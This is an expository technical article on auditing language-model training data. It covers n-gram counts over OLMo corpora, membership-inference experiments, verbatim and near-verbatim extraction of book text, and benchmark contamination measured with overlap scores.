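*OLMo-Detect*, a benchmark for membership inference on OLMo 2, needed documents that were not in the models' training data. It computed the share of each candidate's 13-grams that occur anywhere in that data and kept candidates with a share below 20 percent. The kept documents had an average overlap of 5.3 percent. An earlier benchmark accepted overlap of up to 80 percent, so a document could count as unseen even if most of its wording was in the training data. No candidate from arXiv or Algebraic Stack, a collection of mathematical proofs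 and code, passed the stricter rule.

### Whether a count can overstate exposure

Differences in form can only cause an exact count to miss copies, so Nik Khah's claim that such a count "understates exposure, never overstates it" is right about matching. But exposure also depends on how the developer used the corpus, which can make the count too low or too high as a measure of exposure.

Repeated passes over a corpus raise exposure above the count. Walsh and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 5 trillion tokens of OLMo-mix, or 1.28 passes, and the largest OLMo 2 model went through the mix about one and a half times. Ai2's OLMoE model used the same mix, and *OLMoE* (2024) describes a random reshuffle at the start of each pass. If the 13-billion-parameter model's data was also reshuffled, so that its second pass covered a random 28 percent of documents, then a sentence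 with one copy appeared in training once or twice, and a sentence with a hundred copies in separate documents appeared about 128 times, give or take five. The relative uncertainty in exposure is therefore greatest for rare text.

A count overstates exposure when the developer trained on only part of the corpus. OLMo 2's mid-training pool holds about 843 billion tokens, but mid-training for the 7-billion-parameter model used a sample of 50 billion, or 6 percent. Ten copies of a text in the pool would mean 0.6 exposures on average, with large differences between sources because the developers sampled some more heavily than others.

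Mid-training also makes exposure harder to define. Walsh and colleagues ran this stage three times from the same starting point, with the data in different random orders, and averaged the weights of the three models. If a sentence appeared once in each run, it is unclear whether to count that as one exposure or three for the final model.

An index of the full corpus can also count text that a partly trained model has not yet been trained on. Developers of open models often publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. One benchmark that *OLMo-Detect* reviews uses text that first appeared in OLMo-7B's training between steps 400,000 and 500,000. A full-corpus index would count that text even in an audit of a checkpoint from step 100,000.

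A count can also overstate exposure if the training data was filtered after the index was built. *OLMoE* describes a filter that removes any document in which a short sequence repeats 32 or more times in a row. An index built before such a filter is applied includes documents the model was never trained on. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compares three models of 1.5 billion parameters. One was trained on the C4 corpus, and the other two on versions of C4 with either near-duplicate documents or repeated strings of 50 tokens removed. The two models trained on deduplicated data memorised less. A count in the original C4 overstates their exposure by an unknown amount, because deduplication always misses some copies.

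The count is a lower bound on exposure only if the model trained on all the indexed text at least once. This holds, at least approximately, for the finished OLMo 2 models in Nik Khah's experiment, but auditors who apply the rule to other models need to check it again.

### What a pretraining index leaves out

A pretraining index omits text from later training stages, which is small in volume but has an outsized influence on how a model answers questions. OLMo 2's mid-training data include 17 billion tokens of instructions with answers, 1.26 billion tokens from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics, nearly all of it synthetic. Synthetic text is especially hard to trace by exact matching because a language model may have reworded a known problem.

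Ai2 built a broader index for OLMoTrace, a tool that highlights passages of a model's answer that also occur in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, list what it covers for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model:

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

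The later stages make up less than 1 percent of the index. The mid-training row leaves out sources already in the pretraining corpus. Its 81 million documents match the combined size of the instruction, Stack Exchange and mathematics collections, so the index apparently contains those collections in full.

The index counts a web page once even if the model was trained on it again in mid-training, which understates exposure. It also counts every document in the newly added collections, including any that the mid-training samples left out, which can overstate exposure. Neither problem matters much for OLMoTrace's purpose of finding where a phrase occurs.

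Infini-gram's public service offers both this index and the one for OLMo-mix alone. An auditor can count a string in each and subtract to find how many copies come from later stages.

Some matches in post-training data need a different interpretation because the matched text was used as an example of what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to produce the better one than the worse one. A match in the worse answer is still an exposure.

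In reinforcement learning, a model learns partly from its own answers, which no index of the original data contains. The amount of such training can also change after release. Ettinger and colleagues produced Olmo 3.1 Think by resuming reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, with extra passes over the same problems. An index would give the same counts for both models, though the newer one was trained on the problems more times.

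### Counting in a proxy corpus

When a developer keeps its training data private, auditors sometimes count in a public corpus that they expect to be similar. Jia and colleagues compared the answers of LLaMA 65B with counts from RedPajama, an imitation of LLaMA's training data. At one point they mistakenly describe LLaMA as pretrained on RedPajama itself.

Using Pile counts as a proxy for OLMo-mix counts can produce large errors, as the weak agreement between Nik Khah's counts from the two corpora suggests. Across sentences, the ratio of the OLMo-mix count to the Pile count was 0.44 at the tenth percentile and 12 at the ninetieth. Because the ratio varies this much, multiplying every Pile count by the same factor would not correct the error.

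Novels may be an unusually hard case. OLMo-mix contains no collection of books apart from Wikibooks, so most of its copies of novels must come from web pages. RedPajama is probably much closer to LLaMA's data than the Pile is to OLMo-mix.

The frequency of even a common name varies between corpora. According to the documentation of the two infini-gram services, "University of Washington" occurs 2.35 million times in RedPajama and 3.20 million times in DCLM-baseline, but per token it is 2.3 times as frequent in RedPajama.

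Proxies work better for very famous text. All twelve famous lines were more common in OLMo-mix than in the Pile, and the ratio between the two counts varied sixfold across them, compared with 27-fold for ordinary sentences from the novels. A proxy can therefore support the claim that the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* appeared far more often in a closed model's training data than a sentence from the middle of the novel, but it cannot show that a particular sentence appeared there five times or not at all.

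### Approximate search with word vectors

SoftMatcha 2 finds variants that the auditor has not thought of. It represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. For a phrase, Yoneda and colleagues combine the similarities of the individual words, $c_1, c_2, \dots$, into one score:

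$$1-\log_{\beta}\left(1+\sum_i(\beta^{1-c_i}-1)\right), \qquad \beta=10^4$$

The score is close to the similarity of the least similar pair of words. If "gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63 and "medal" and "medals" 0.85, then "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62. An extra or missing word lowers the score further, but only slightly for a word such as "the".

Trying every combination of similar words would take too long, so the program checks the corpus as it goes. For "olympics gold medal", it first lists words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It then adds words similar to "gold" to each, keeps only the pairs that occur, and does the same for "medal". The program would drop an unused pair such as "athletics silvery" before trying any third word. With this and two smaller shortcuts, the number of lookups grew 2.3-fold for each word in the query,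 compared with 5.2-fold without them. Over nine additional words, lookups would increase 1,800-fold with the shortcuts and 2.6-million-fold without them.

The table lists the first five phrases that a search for "olympics gold medalist" returned from FineWeb-Edu, followed by the phrase in twentieth place:

| Phrase | Similarity | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| olympics gold medalist | 100% | 838 |
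| olympics gold medallist | 89.1% | 456 |
| olympic gold medalist | 86.4% | 95,816 |
| olympics silver medalist | 84.8% | 500 |
| olympic gold medallist | 82.0% | 22,506 |
| paralympics gold medalist | 65.6% | 196 |

An exact search for "Olympic gold medallist" finds only 838 matches. The four ways of writing the phrase have 119,616 matches in total, so the exact search misses more than 99 percent of them. But "olympics silver medalist" ranks above one of these four in similarity, although it describes a different achievement. No similarity threshold separates spelling variants from phrases with a different meaning, so an auditor has to read the list and choose which phrases to count.

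SoftMatcha 2 compares single words, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States". It also preserves word order, which rules out many paraphrases. Yoneda and colleagues tested it on queries of up to 10 tokens and retrieved 20 phrases for each, so a low-ranking variant can be missing even if it is common. The method still found leaked benchmark questions that exact search had missed. Their public demo covers only about 100 billion tokens of English.

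### Approximate search with suggested keywords

InfiniSearch looks for documents on the same subject as the query, even if they share no phrase with it. For a query about vicarious trauma, a language model picks out that term as the key one and suggests alternatives such as "compassion fatigue" and "secondary traumatic stress", as well as looser associations such as "burnout prevention". The program turns these into logical queries for infini-gram, for example requiring "vicarious" or "Vicarious" within ten tokens of "trauma" or "Trauma".

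The program then counts the matches for each term. It can search for rare terms alone, but a word like "career" has millions of matches, so it combines common words with a second term. It collects up to 40,000 matches, which came to about 25,700 different documents per query in tests. A small neural network selects the 1,000 documents most similar to the query, and a second, more thorough one reorders the top 100.

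Ruckdeschel and colleagues measured recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds, on 301 queries from a standard retrieval test. Keywords taken from the query alone reached 69.6 percent. Adding alternative terms from Claude Opus 4.6 raised this to 82.3 percent, and adding its looser associations raised it to 85.0 percent. The gain was largest for difficult queries. Average recall for the worst tenth of queries rose from 15.9 to 45.4 percent.

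These figures are an upper limit, because they come from matching every term without a cap. This returned 3.8 million documents per query, of which 228 on average were relevant. After the program narrowed the results to 1,000, recall was 39 percent. BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method, reached 35 percent, or 38 percent with the same suggested terms. The best specialised system that Ruckdeschel and colleagues cite reached 81 percent, but they consider it unusable on a corpus of trillions of tokens.

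InfiniSearch is also slow. On a collection of 33 billion tokens, gathering candidate documents took a median of 32.7 seconds per query, compared with 0.39 seconds for BM25. This excludes the time the language model takes to suggest keywords and about 21 seconds for the first neural filter. Most of the delay comes from the roughly 227 index lookups per query.

The search still depends on exact matches for each keyword, so it misses misspellings and any relevant document that uses none of the suggested terms. It also returns irrelevant documents, such as a page about concussion for "cognitive disruption", a term the model associated with vicarious trauma. The researchers limited each query of OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens to 300 documents to keep the wait short. The resulting ranked selection of documents on a subject can help an auditor find new phrases to count, but it gives no total for the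 corpus.

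## Membership and memorisation

A count can show that a text was in an open model's training data, but not how the text affected the model. Training on a sentence may have lowered the model's loss on it or, at the extreme, left the model able to recite it. Later training may also have erased the effect. Presence in the corpus, an effect on the loss and the ability to reproduce the text each need separate evidence.

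When the corpus is private, people use membership inference to try to work out from a model's behaviour whether a text was in the training data. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. Most published tests relied on guesses about which texts were members. With an open corpus and an index, researchers can look up which texts are members and check the tests' results.

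### How researchers test for reproduction

The usual test of memorisation is extraction. A researcher takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix) and compares its continuation with the remaining 50 (the suffix). The model normally uses greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step and so always gives the same result. Verbatim extraction requires the continuation to match the suffix exactly.

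Verbatim extraction is a strict standard. In *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 1 13B a prefix from *The Great Gatsby* that begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy". The greedy continuation matches the novel until the end of the passage, where it has an ellipsis instead of a full stop. It therefore fails the verbatim test, but would count as a near-verbatim extraction, which allows a few differences. The usual measure of difference is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other.

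Greedy decoding also differs from normal use, in which a program usually picks each token at random according to its probability. Researchers therefore compute the probability of the exact suffix *s* after the prefix *c*:

$$p(s \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{50} P(s_t \mid c, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

One pass of the model over the known text gives all 50 token probabilities, so the model doesn't have to generate anything. In the *Gatsby* example their product is 0.143, so the model would produce Fitzgerald's exact words about once in seven tries. That is high for a product of 50 probabilities, since 50 tokens at 0.9 each would give only 0.005. Researchers commonly count a passage as extracted if the product is at least 0.001, which requires a geometric mean of 0.87 per token.

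The probability of a near-verbatim match is harder to compute because it is a sum over every acceptable variant. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two places. Random sampling could estimate the sum, but reliable estimates near the 0.001 threshold take about 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, use a method that needs less computation. Their program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the final continuations that lie within five edits of the true suffix. The total is a lower bound because the program may have dropped some variants. For the *Gatsby* passage it is 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text.

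They applied all four versions of the test to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data. The table gives the share that they could extract from the 32-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The choice of definition alone changed the measured rate fourfold. Rates for Wikipedia text written after the model's training cutoff stayed close to zero under every definition.

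Extraction finds only the text that comes out in response to a particular prompt. Counterfactual memorisation is a broader notion. It compares a model trained with a text *x* and a model trained on the same data without it:

$$m(x) = L_{\text{with}}(x) - L_{\text{without}}(x)$$

Here L is the model's average log-probability per token of the text. The two notions can give opposite results. If a software licence occurs ten thousand times in a corpus, deleting one copy makes almost no difference, so that copy's counterfactual memorisation is close to zero, even if the model reproduces the licence exactly.

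Auditors expect counts to matter largely because of the 2022 paper *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, which compared extraction with counts of duplicated text in the Pile. Its main result, as Nik Khah summarises it, is that verbatim extraction increases with the number of copies in the corpus, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. Nik Khah set out to find the number of copies at which a particular sentence begins to affect a model, which this trend across many passages doesn't give.

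### Looking for exposure in the loss

Nik Khah's simplest test classifies a sentence as a member if OLMo 2 1B has a low loss on it. The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random member has a lower loss than a random non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

The members were 162 sentences from the middle of the six novels. Nik Khah made most of the non-members by replacing one word of a sentence with a near-synonym, such as "cottage" for "house", and checking that the new sentence had a count of zero. The test scored 0.60. Sentences with more copies did not score higher. Those with 1 to 9 copies scored 0.66, those with 10 to 99 scored 0.59, and those with 100 to 999 scored 0.57, all within the margin of error. Twelve famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, scored 0.83 against ten edited versions. With so few lines, the 95 percent interval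 is wide, from 0.65 to 0.98.

Thirteen of the 115 non-members slightly lowered the score for ordinary sentences. They were unedited sentences from the novels that had no exact match in the corpus. The corpus contains those novels, so OLMo 2 had probably trained on these sentences in a slightly different form, and its median loss on them was lower than on the members. Without them the AUC rises to 0.63, which is still poor.

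Some sentences are easier to predict than others, which complicates any comparison between different sentences. Nik Khah's main experiment avoids this problem by running each sentence through both OLMo 2 and Pythia. If exposure lowers loss, OLMo 2 should do relatively well on sentences that are relatively common in OLMo-mix, and Pythia on those relatively common in the Pile. The experiment used all 747 sentences with counts in both corpora and compared each only with others from the same novel.

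The rank correlation between the difference in counts and the difference in loss was −0.084 for the models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.065 for those with 12 and 13 billion. The second correlation falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.067). As expected, more copies went with lower loss, but each correlation accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation.

Comparing whole novels would have given a much more striking figure, −0.94 for the 7-billion pair, but that figure rests on only six points. OLMo 2 may also predict Melville better than Pythia does because of other text in its corpus, however many copies of *Moby Dick* it contains. If memorisation caused the pattern, it should be stronger in larger models; the larger pair gave −0.49.

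Comparing each sentence with its own one-word edit would be a misleading test of membership. The original had a lower loss in at least 92 percent of pairs, usually by about 0.4 nats per token, which makes each token about 1.5 times as probable, so the test would score above 0.9. But the gap was about the same for sentences with one copy as for those with hundreds. OLMo 2 gives "quite a week" a lower loss than "rather a week" mainly because Austen's word fits better.

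The gap looks like memorisation only above a thousand copies. For the twelve famous lines, it grew from 0.55 nats in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.79 at 7 billion and 0.93 at 13 billion. No group of ordinary sentences showed as much growth.

Nik Khah kept the twelve famous lines as members but replaced the edited non-member controls with newly written modern sentences. The AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.94. The members and the model were unchanged, so the whole increase came from the choice of controls. At 13 billion parameters, the test separated the famous lines perfectly from both kinds of control, so the comparison is uninformative at that size.

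Nik Khah argues that the trace of exposure is faint at ordinary counts. At very high counts it is strong, but the sentences are famous and therefore common in both corpora, so the effect of the copies cannot be separated from whatever else is special about famous lines. The argument is convincing about the loss test, but it rests on six novels, twelve famous lines and sentences of 10 to 16 words. The 13-billion-parameter results also come from models run at reduced numerical precision, which may have obscured a weak effect. Nik Khah acknowledges that a better experiment would plant new text in a training run.

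### Planting documents in a training run

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) describes such an experiment by a group at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. The group started from Ai2's checkpoint and repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, a stage of 50 billion tokens. They used the same data in the same order, except that they replaced 0.2 percent of the chunks with their own documents. The model Ai2 released from the original run served as the control.

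The documents came in 7,814 pairs, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. The documents in each pair were similar in length and about equally hard for the model to predict. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data. For documents meant to be new, the researchers first searched the model's entire training data for shared passages of 40 words or more, and replaced 156 candidates.

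They measured the effect of training on a document in two steps. The gain is the document's average log-probability per token in the new model minus the same figure in Ai2's model. The effect is the gain of the planted document minus the gain of its partner:

$$\text{effect} = \left[L_{\text{new}}(d_{\text{in}}) - L_{\text{Ai2}}(d_{\text{in}})\right] - \left[L_{\text{new}}(d_{\text{out}}) - L_{\text{Ai2}}(d_{\text{out}})\right]$$

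The new model's predictions improved by 0.042 nats per token even on arXiv papers that the team had held out, apparently because it had trained on so many other arXiv papers. Training on a paper itself added only another 0.023. Without the held-out papers for comparison, the researchers would have mistaken the effect of training on other arXiv papers for the effect of training on the individual papers.

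Across 4,832 pairs of new documents seen once in training, the average effect was 0.022 nats per token, or about 2 percent more probability for each token. The planted document gained more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs, which leaves no doubt that the effect exists on average.

Membership testing is far less useful for judging a single document. A test on the loss alone had an AUC of 0.519, barely better than guessing, and the best test without a second model reached 0.566. Using Ai2's model for comparison raised the AUC to 0.767, but at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members, this test caught only 3.8 percent of members. If an auditor screened 100,000 documents, 200 of them members, the test would flag about 8 members and nearly 1,000 non-members. A refined version that allows for the noise in each document's score caught 8.8 percent of members.

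The basic test, with a separate threshold for each source, detected 52 percent of the Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5 percent of the full arXiv papers. The average effect was similar for both, but the papers' scores varied much more.

Repetition made a large difference. For arXiv papers planted more than once, the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies:

| Copies | Average effect (nats per token) | Members caught at 1% false positives |
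|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

At 32 copies the effect was 0.73 nats, which roughly doubles the probability of each token. The detection rates are less certain than the averages, because most numbers of copies had only about 100 pairs.

The experiment supports Nik Khah's warnings about method. Loss alone hardly reveals membership when the non-members are as difficult as the members, and the effect of related text can look like exposure to the text itself. The gain among held-out arXiv papers is the same kind of problem as the difference between Melville and Conan Doyle.

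With a suitable comparison model, the trace of exposure is measurable after one copy and often detectable in individual papers after eight, which revises the idea that exposure leaves little trace below about a thousand copies. Nik Khah's threshold therefore probably reflects the loss test and the short sentences more than how much a model retains. When Banaei and colleagues scored only the first 16 tokens of their longer arXiv papers, about the length of one of Nik Khah's sentences, the AUC was 0.587, compared with 0.726 for the first 4,096 tokens. OLMo 2 and Pythia also differ in far more than their exposure to a sentence, so neither is a good guide to how the other would have scored that sentence without exposure.

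The proportional growth is good evidence that a count can serve as a dose, but eight copies in a pretraining corpus are not equivalent to eight copies planted in the last 50 billion tokens. Banaei and colleagues scored every document at 24 points during the run. Documents planted in the first sixth of mid-training kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end. Those planted near the end kept 82 percent, but their peaks were much lower because weight updates shrink to zero over this stage. These two tendencies nearly cancelled out, so the effect in the final model had almost no relation to when it trained on the document. OLMo 2's copies of *Moby Dick* were spread over 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, under a different schedule, and nobody has measured how much of their effect remains. The experiment also used only one small model.

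Evidence accumulates quickly across a collection of documents. With Ai2's model for comparison, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the planted documents had been in the training data. Matching matters as much as the number of pairs. When the researchers compared 13 held-out arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as members more than 99.9 percent of the time. After Ai2's full post-training recipe, which turns the model into a chatbot, 89 percent of the average effect remained.

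### Extraction from books

Extraction tests also need non-members, because a capable model can complete many texts that were not in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries written after its cutoff. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.5 percent of the training passages and about 1.8 percent of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation did not depend on training on the passage. It correctly produced the next 50 tokens for 0.74 percent of the training passages and for one new passage, which turned out to be in the training data.

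For this reason, the customary minimum is fifty tokens, or about 37 words. A dispute over another study illustrates the risk of counting shorter matches. The 2026 paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that commercial models, after further training on one author's books, could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a different book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts any run of five matching words, anywhere in the book. The original researchers collected 100 outputs for every excerpt, about a hundred times as much text as the book itself, and each prompt contained a detailed summary of the excerpt. They did remove five-word phrases that also occurred in the prompt.

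Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction. But a phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear in any novel, and according to Cooper the paper includes no test on books from outside the training data. Cooper helped develop competing measures and so is not neutral. Still, without such a test nobody can tell how much of the 85 to 90 percent is coincidence.

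In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 whole books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers are known to have used. They slid a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters. At each step they computed the probability that the model would produce the second half of the window when given the first. *The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 windows.

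Most of the models did not memorise most of the books. The main exception, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely, and the researchers could generate nearly the whole of *Harry Potter* from its first few words. An average extraction rate over a corpus hides such cases. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also recovered long stretches of copyrighted books from several commercial models.

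The threshold of 0.001 is cautious, and Cooper and colleagues later replaced it with one that depends on the book. They paired each of four books with a newer one by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff, and removed quotations of older works from the newer book. The highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any remaining 50-token passage of the newer book became the threshold for the older one. These thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one passage of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, exceeded its threshold.

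Much of this text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95 percent confidence. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. An attacker making 100,000 attempts per passage could reproduce 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, or 18.7 percent with up to five edits. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for text that passes the comparison with non-members and could realistically be generated.

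Requiring an exact match misses more memorised text as models grow. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby* and found 76 passages that they could extract from the 7-billion-parameter model only by allowing small edits. The 70-billion-parameter model had 1,606 such passages, and it had no chance of producing four-fifths of them exactly. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash. The model may have trained on several editions of the novel, which an exact count would also treat as different texts.

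None of these results relates a book's memorisation to its count in the training data. Llama's full training data is private, so outsiders cannot check whether it contained far more copies of *Harry Potter* than of *Killer Instinct*, though this is plausible.

### Reproduction without a training prefix

Extraction tests start from training text, which most users never type. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how often models reproduce training text from other starting points. They built infini-gram indexes of the full pretraining corpora of three open models. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma with further training, mostly in Danish. Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters, and its index takes up 52 terabytes.

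For each model, the researchers generated 10,000 texts from each kind of prompt and searched the index for the longest stretch of each text that also occurs in the corpus. They removed any ordinary prompt that itself occurred there. The table shows how many of the outputs contained a match of at least 50 tokens:

| Prompt | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
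| A sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| None | 1.9–41.4% |

The models rarely copied at length when prompted with ordinary sentences, but they copied a surprising amount with no prompt. Olmo 3 had the highest figure, 41.4 percent, and 72 of the 100 matches that the researchers inspected for it were coding exercises or other code. Comma mostly produced licences, code and standard web-page text. Searching Common Pile for DFM Decoder's output gave the lowest figure, because that model mostly writes Danish when it has no prompt.

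Most of the copied text was common. The first 50 tokens of a long match typically occurred between 18 and 71 times in Olmo 3's corpus, depending on the prompt. But long matches with a count of one also appeared in 6.6 percent of Comma's unprompted outputs, and in 5.1 percent of those that began from training documents. Some of these passages may have near-copies that an exact count leaves out, so they do not prove that a single exposure was enough for memorisation.

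With the index, Barmina and colleagues also found copying that a standard extraction test would miss. An extraction test compares the output with one expected ending, whereas they compared it with the whole corpus. When the prompt was the start of a training document, only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of outputs continued with the next 50 tokens of that document. Most of the long matches came from other documents.

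These figures do not measure how often chatbot users receive copied text, because all three models are base models without post-training and the prompts were not real user requests. A request that names a book or author might lead to more copying than an everyday sentence.

### Completing text removed from the corpus

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that completes a long passage word for word must have had that passage in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, they deleted such passages from the data and trained again.

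Researchers trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model the first 25 and checked whether it produced the other 25 exactly. It did so for 151,598 sequences. The researchers deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. An index of the new corpus would return a count of zero for all of them, yet the new model still completed about 40 percent of them.

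To find out why, the researchers searched the training data for text fewer than 20 edits away from a random sample of these sequences. They found near-copies of every sequence in the sample, because the deletion had removed only exact copies. One would expect this from the work of Shilov and colleagues, whose planted near-copies had a large share of the effect of exact copies.

Software licences are an obvious candidate for such text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the removal test on OLMo 2 1B. Much of the text that the model could complete in that test was licences and other boilerplate, including a copyright notice dated 2013. An exact filter that deletes this notice will leave the same notice dated 2012 or 2014, and a model can learn nearly all the wording from those copies.

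Liu and colleagues also tried a much stricter filter, deleting any 50-token stretch of the corpus that shared five consecutive tokens with a target sequence. A model trained on the filtered corpus still completed about 1 percent of the targets, mostly patterns that anyone could continue, such as a list of Roman numerals. They found no case of a model producing an unpredictable passage without similar text in its training data.

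They then showed that someone could deliberately train a model to complete a text that an exact search of the training data would not find. They took three recent texts that the models under test could not, or almost certainly did not, have in their training data, including a Google blog post about a quantum chip. They made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for instance by replacing random tokens or changing the case of letters. After brief training on these copies, models could complete the original text. Even a model with half a billion parameters could do it when half the tokens in each copy were random, because different copies preserved different tokens. No copy contained a long stretch of the original that an exact search could match. A developer could use this method to train on test questions without triggering an n-gram check.

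Cooper and colleagues criticise Liu and colleagues for treating sequences with near-copies in the corpus as non-members, and for suggesting that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. The criticism is partly unfair, since Liu and colleagues themselves report the near-copies and blame the definition of membership. Both groups agree that a model can learn a passage from text that does not match it exactly. Cooper and colleagues count such a passage as a member, although a corpus index gives it a count of zero.

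If a model can complete a passage whose count is zero, an auditor should therefore search for shorter pieces of the passage, as with any other unexpected zero. If even the five-token pieces are missing, the model is probably continuing a pattern without having stored the passage. The auditor can check this by running a completion test on a similar model with different training data. Liu and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 XL, an older model of the same size, and it completed a larger share of the surviving sequences as their filter became stricter.

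## Contamination of benchmarks

GPQA is a test of 448 graduate-level science questions. Xu and colleagues used infini-gram mini to search a public web crawl from January 2025 and found a blog post that quotes one of these questions. A model trained on the post only if its developer used that crawl and kept the page. Even then, the model's GPQA score may not have risen. The post leaves out the answer, and the model may have forgotten the question or been able to answer it anyway.

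Strictly speaking, contamination means that a model's training data contain test questions or answers. Most published contamination rates measure only the overlap between a benchmark and a public corpus. A corpus index can measure this overlap and can establish contamination for models trained on the indexed corpus.

### The overlap score

To catch copies with small changes, Xu and colleagues cut each question into overlapping windows of 50 characters, with one window starting at each word, and look up every window separately. The overlap score η (the Greek letter eta) is the share of windows that occur at least once in the corpus:

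$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of windows with a count above zero}}{\text{number of windows}}$$

An item counts as clean if η is below 20 percent, dirty if it is 80 percent or more, and suspicious in between. The thresholds come from Meta's Llama 2 paper, which used other names for the three levels.

Suppose a question has 20 windows, which makes it about 28 words long. If the corpus contains an exact copy, η is 1.00 and the question is labelled dirty. If the only copy has a different word near the middle, about nine windows fail to match, because 50 characters cover about nine words. The other 11 still match, so η falls to 11/20 = 0.55 and the label changes to suspicious. If another word ten places further on also differs, nine more windows fail. η is then 0.10 and the question is labelled clean, although a reader would still recognise the copy.

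The effect of an edit depends on its position and on the length of the question. Changing the first word breaks only one window. Changing a word in the middle of a 60-word question breaks nine of about 52 windows, which leaves η at 0.83, so the question is still classed as dirty. Short questions are therefore easier to miss after an edit, but they also produce more false matches. "Where do you buy vegetables?", from a test of common sense, is shorter than one window, and the search matched it to unrelated dialogue.

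η is 1.00 whether the corpus contains one copy of a question or a thousand. The difference matters, because Banaei and colleagues' planted documents had a larger effect the more often they were repeated. An auditor who finds a dirty item should therefore also look at the counts of its windows. The windows may also match in different documents, so a high score does not prove that any one page contains the whole question.

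### How much test text is on the web

Xu and colleagues computed η for the test sets of 24 benchmarks, using a sample of 1,000 items from the larger ones. They searched the Pile, DCLM-baseline and two monthly crawls of the web. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for eight of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl | February 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
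| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME-2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
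| HumanEval (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

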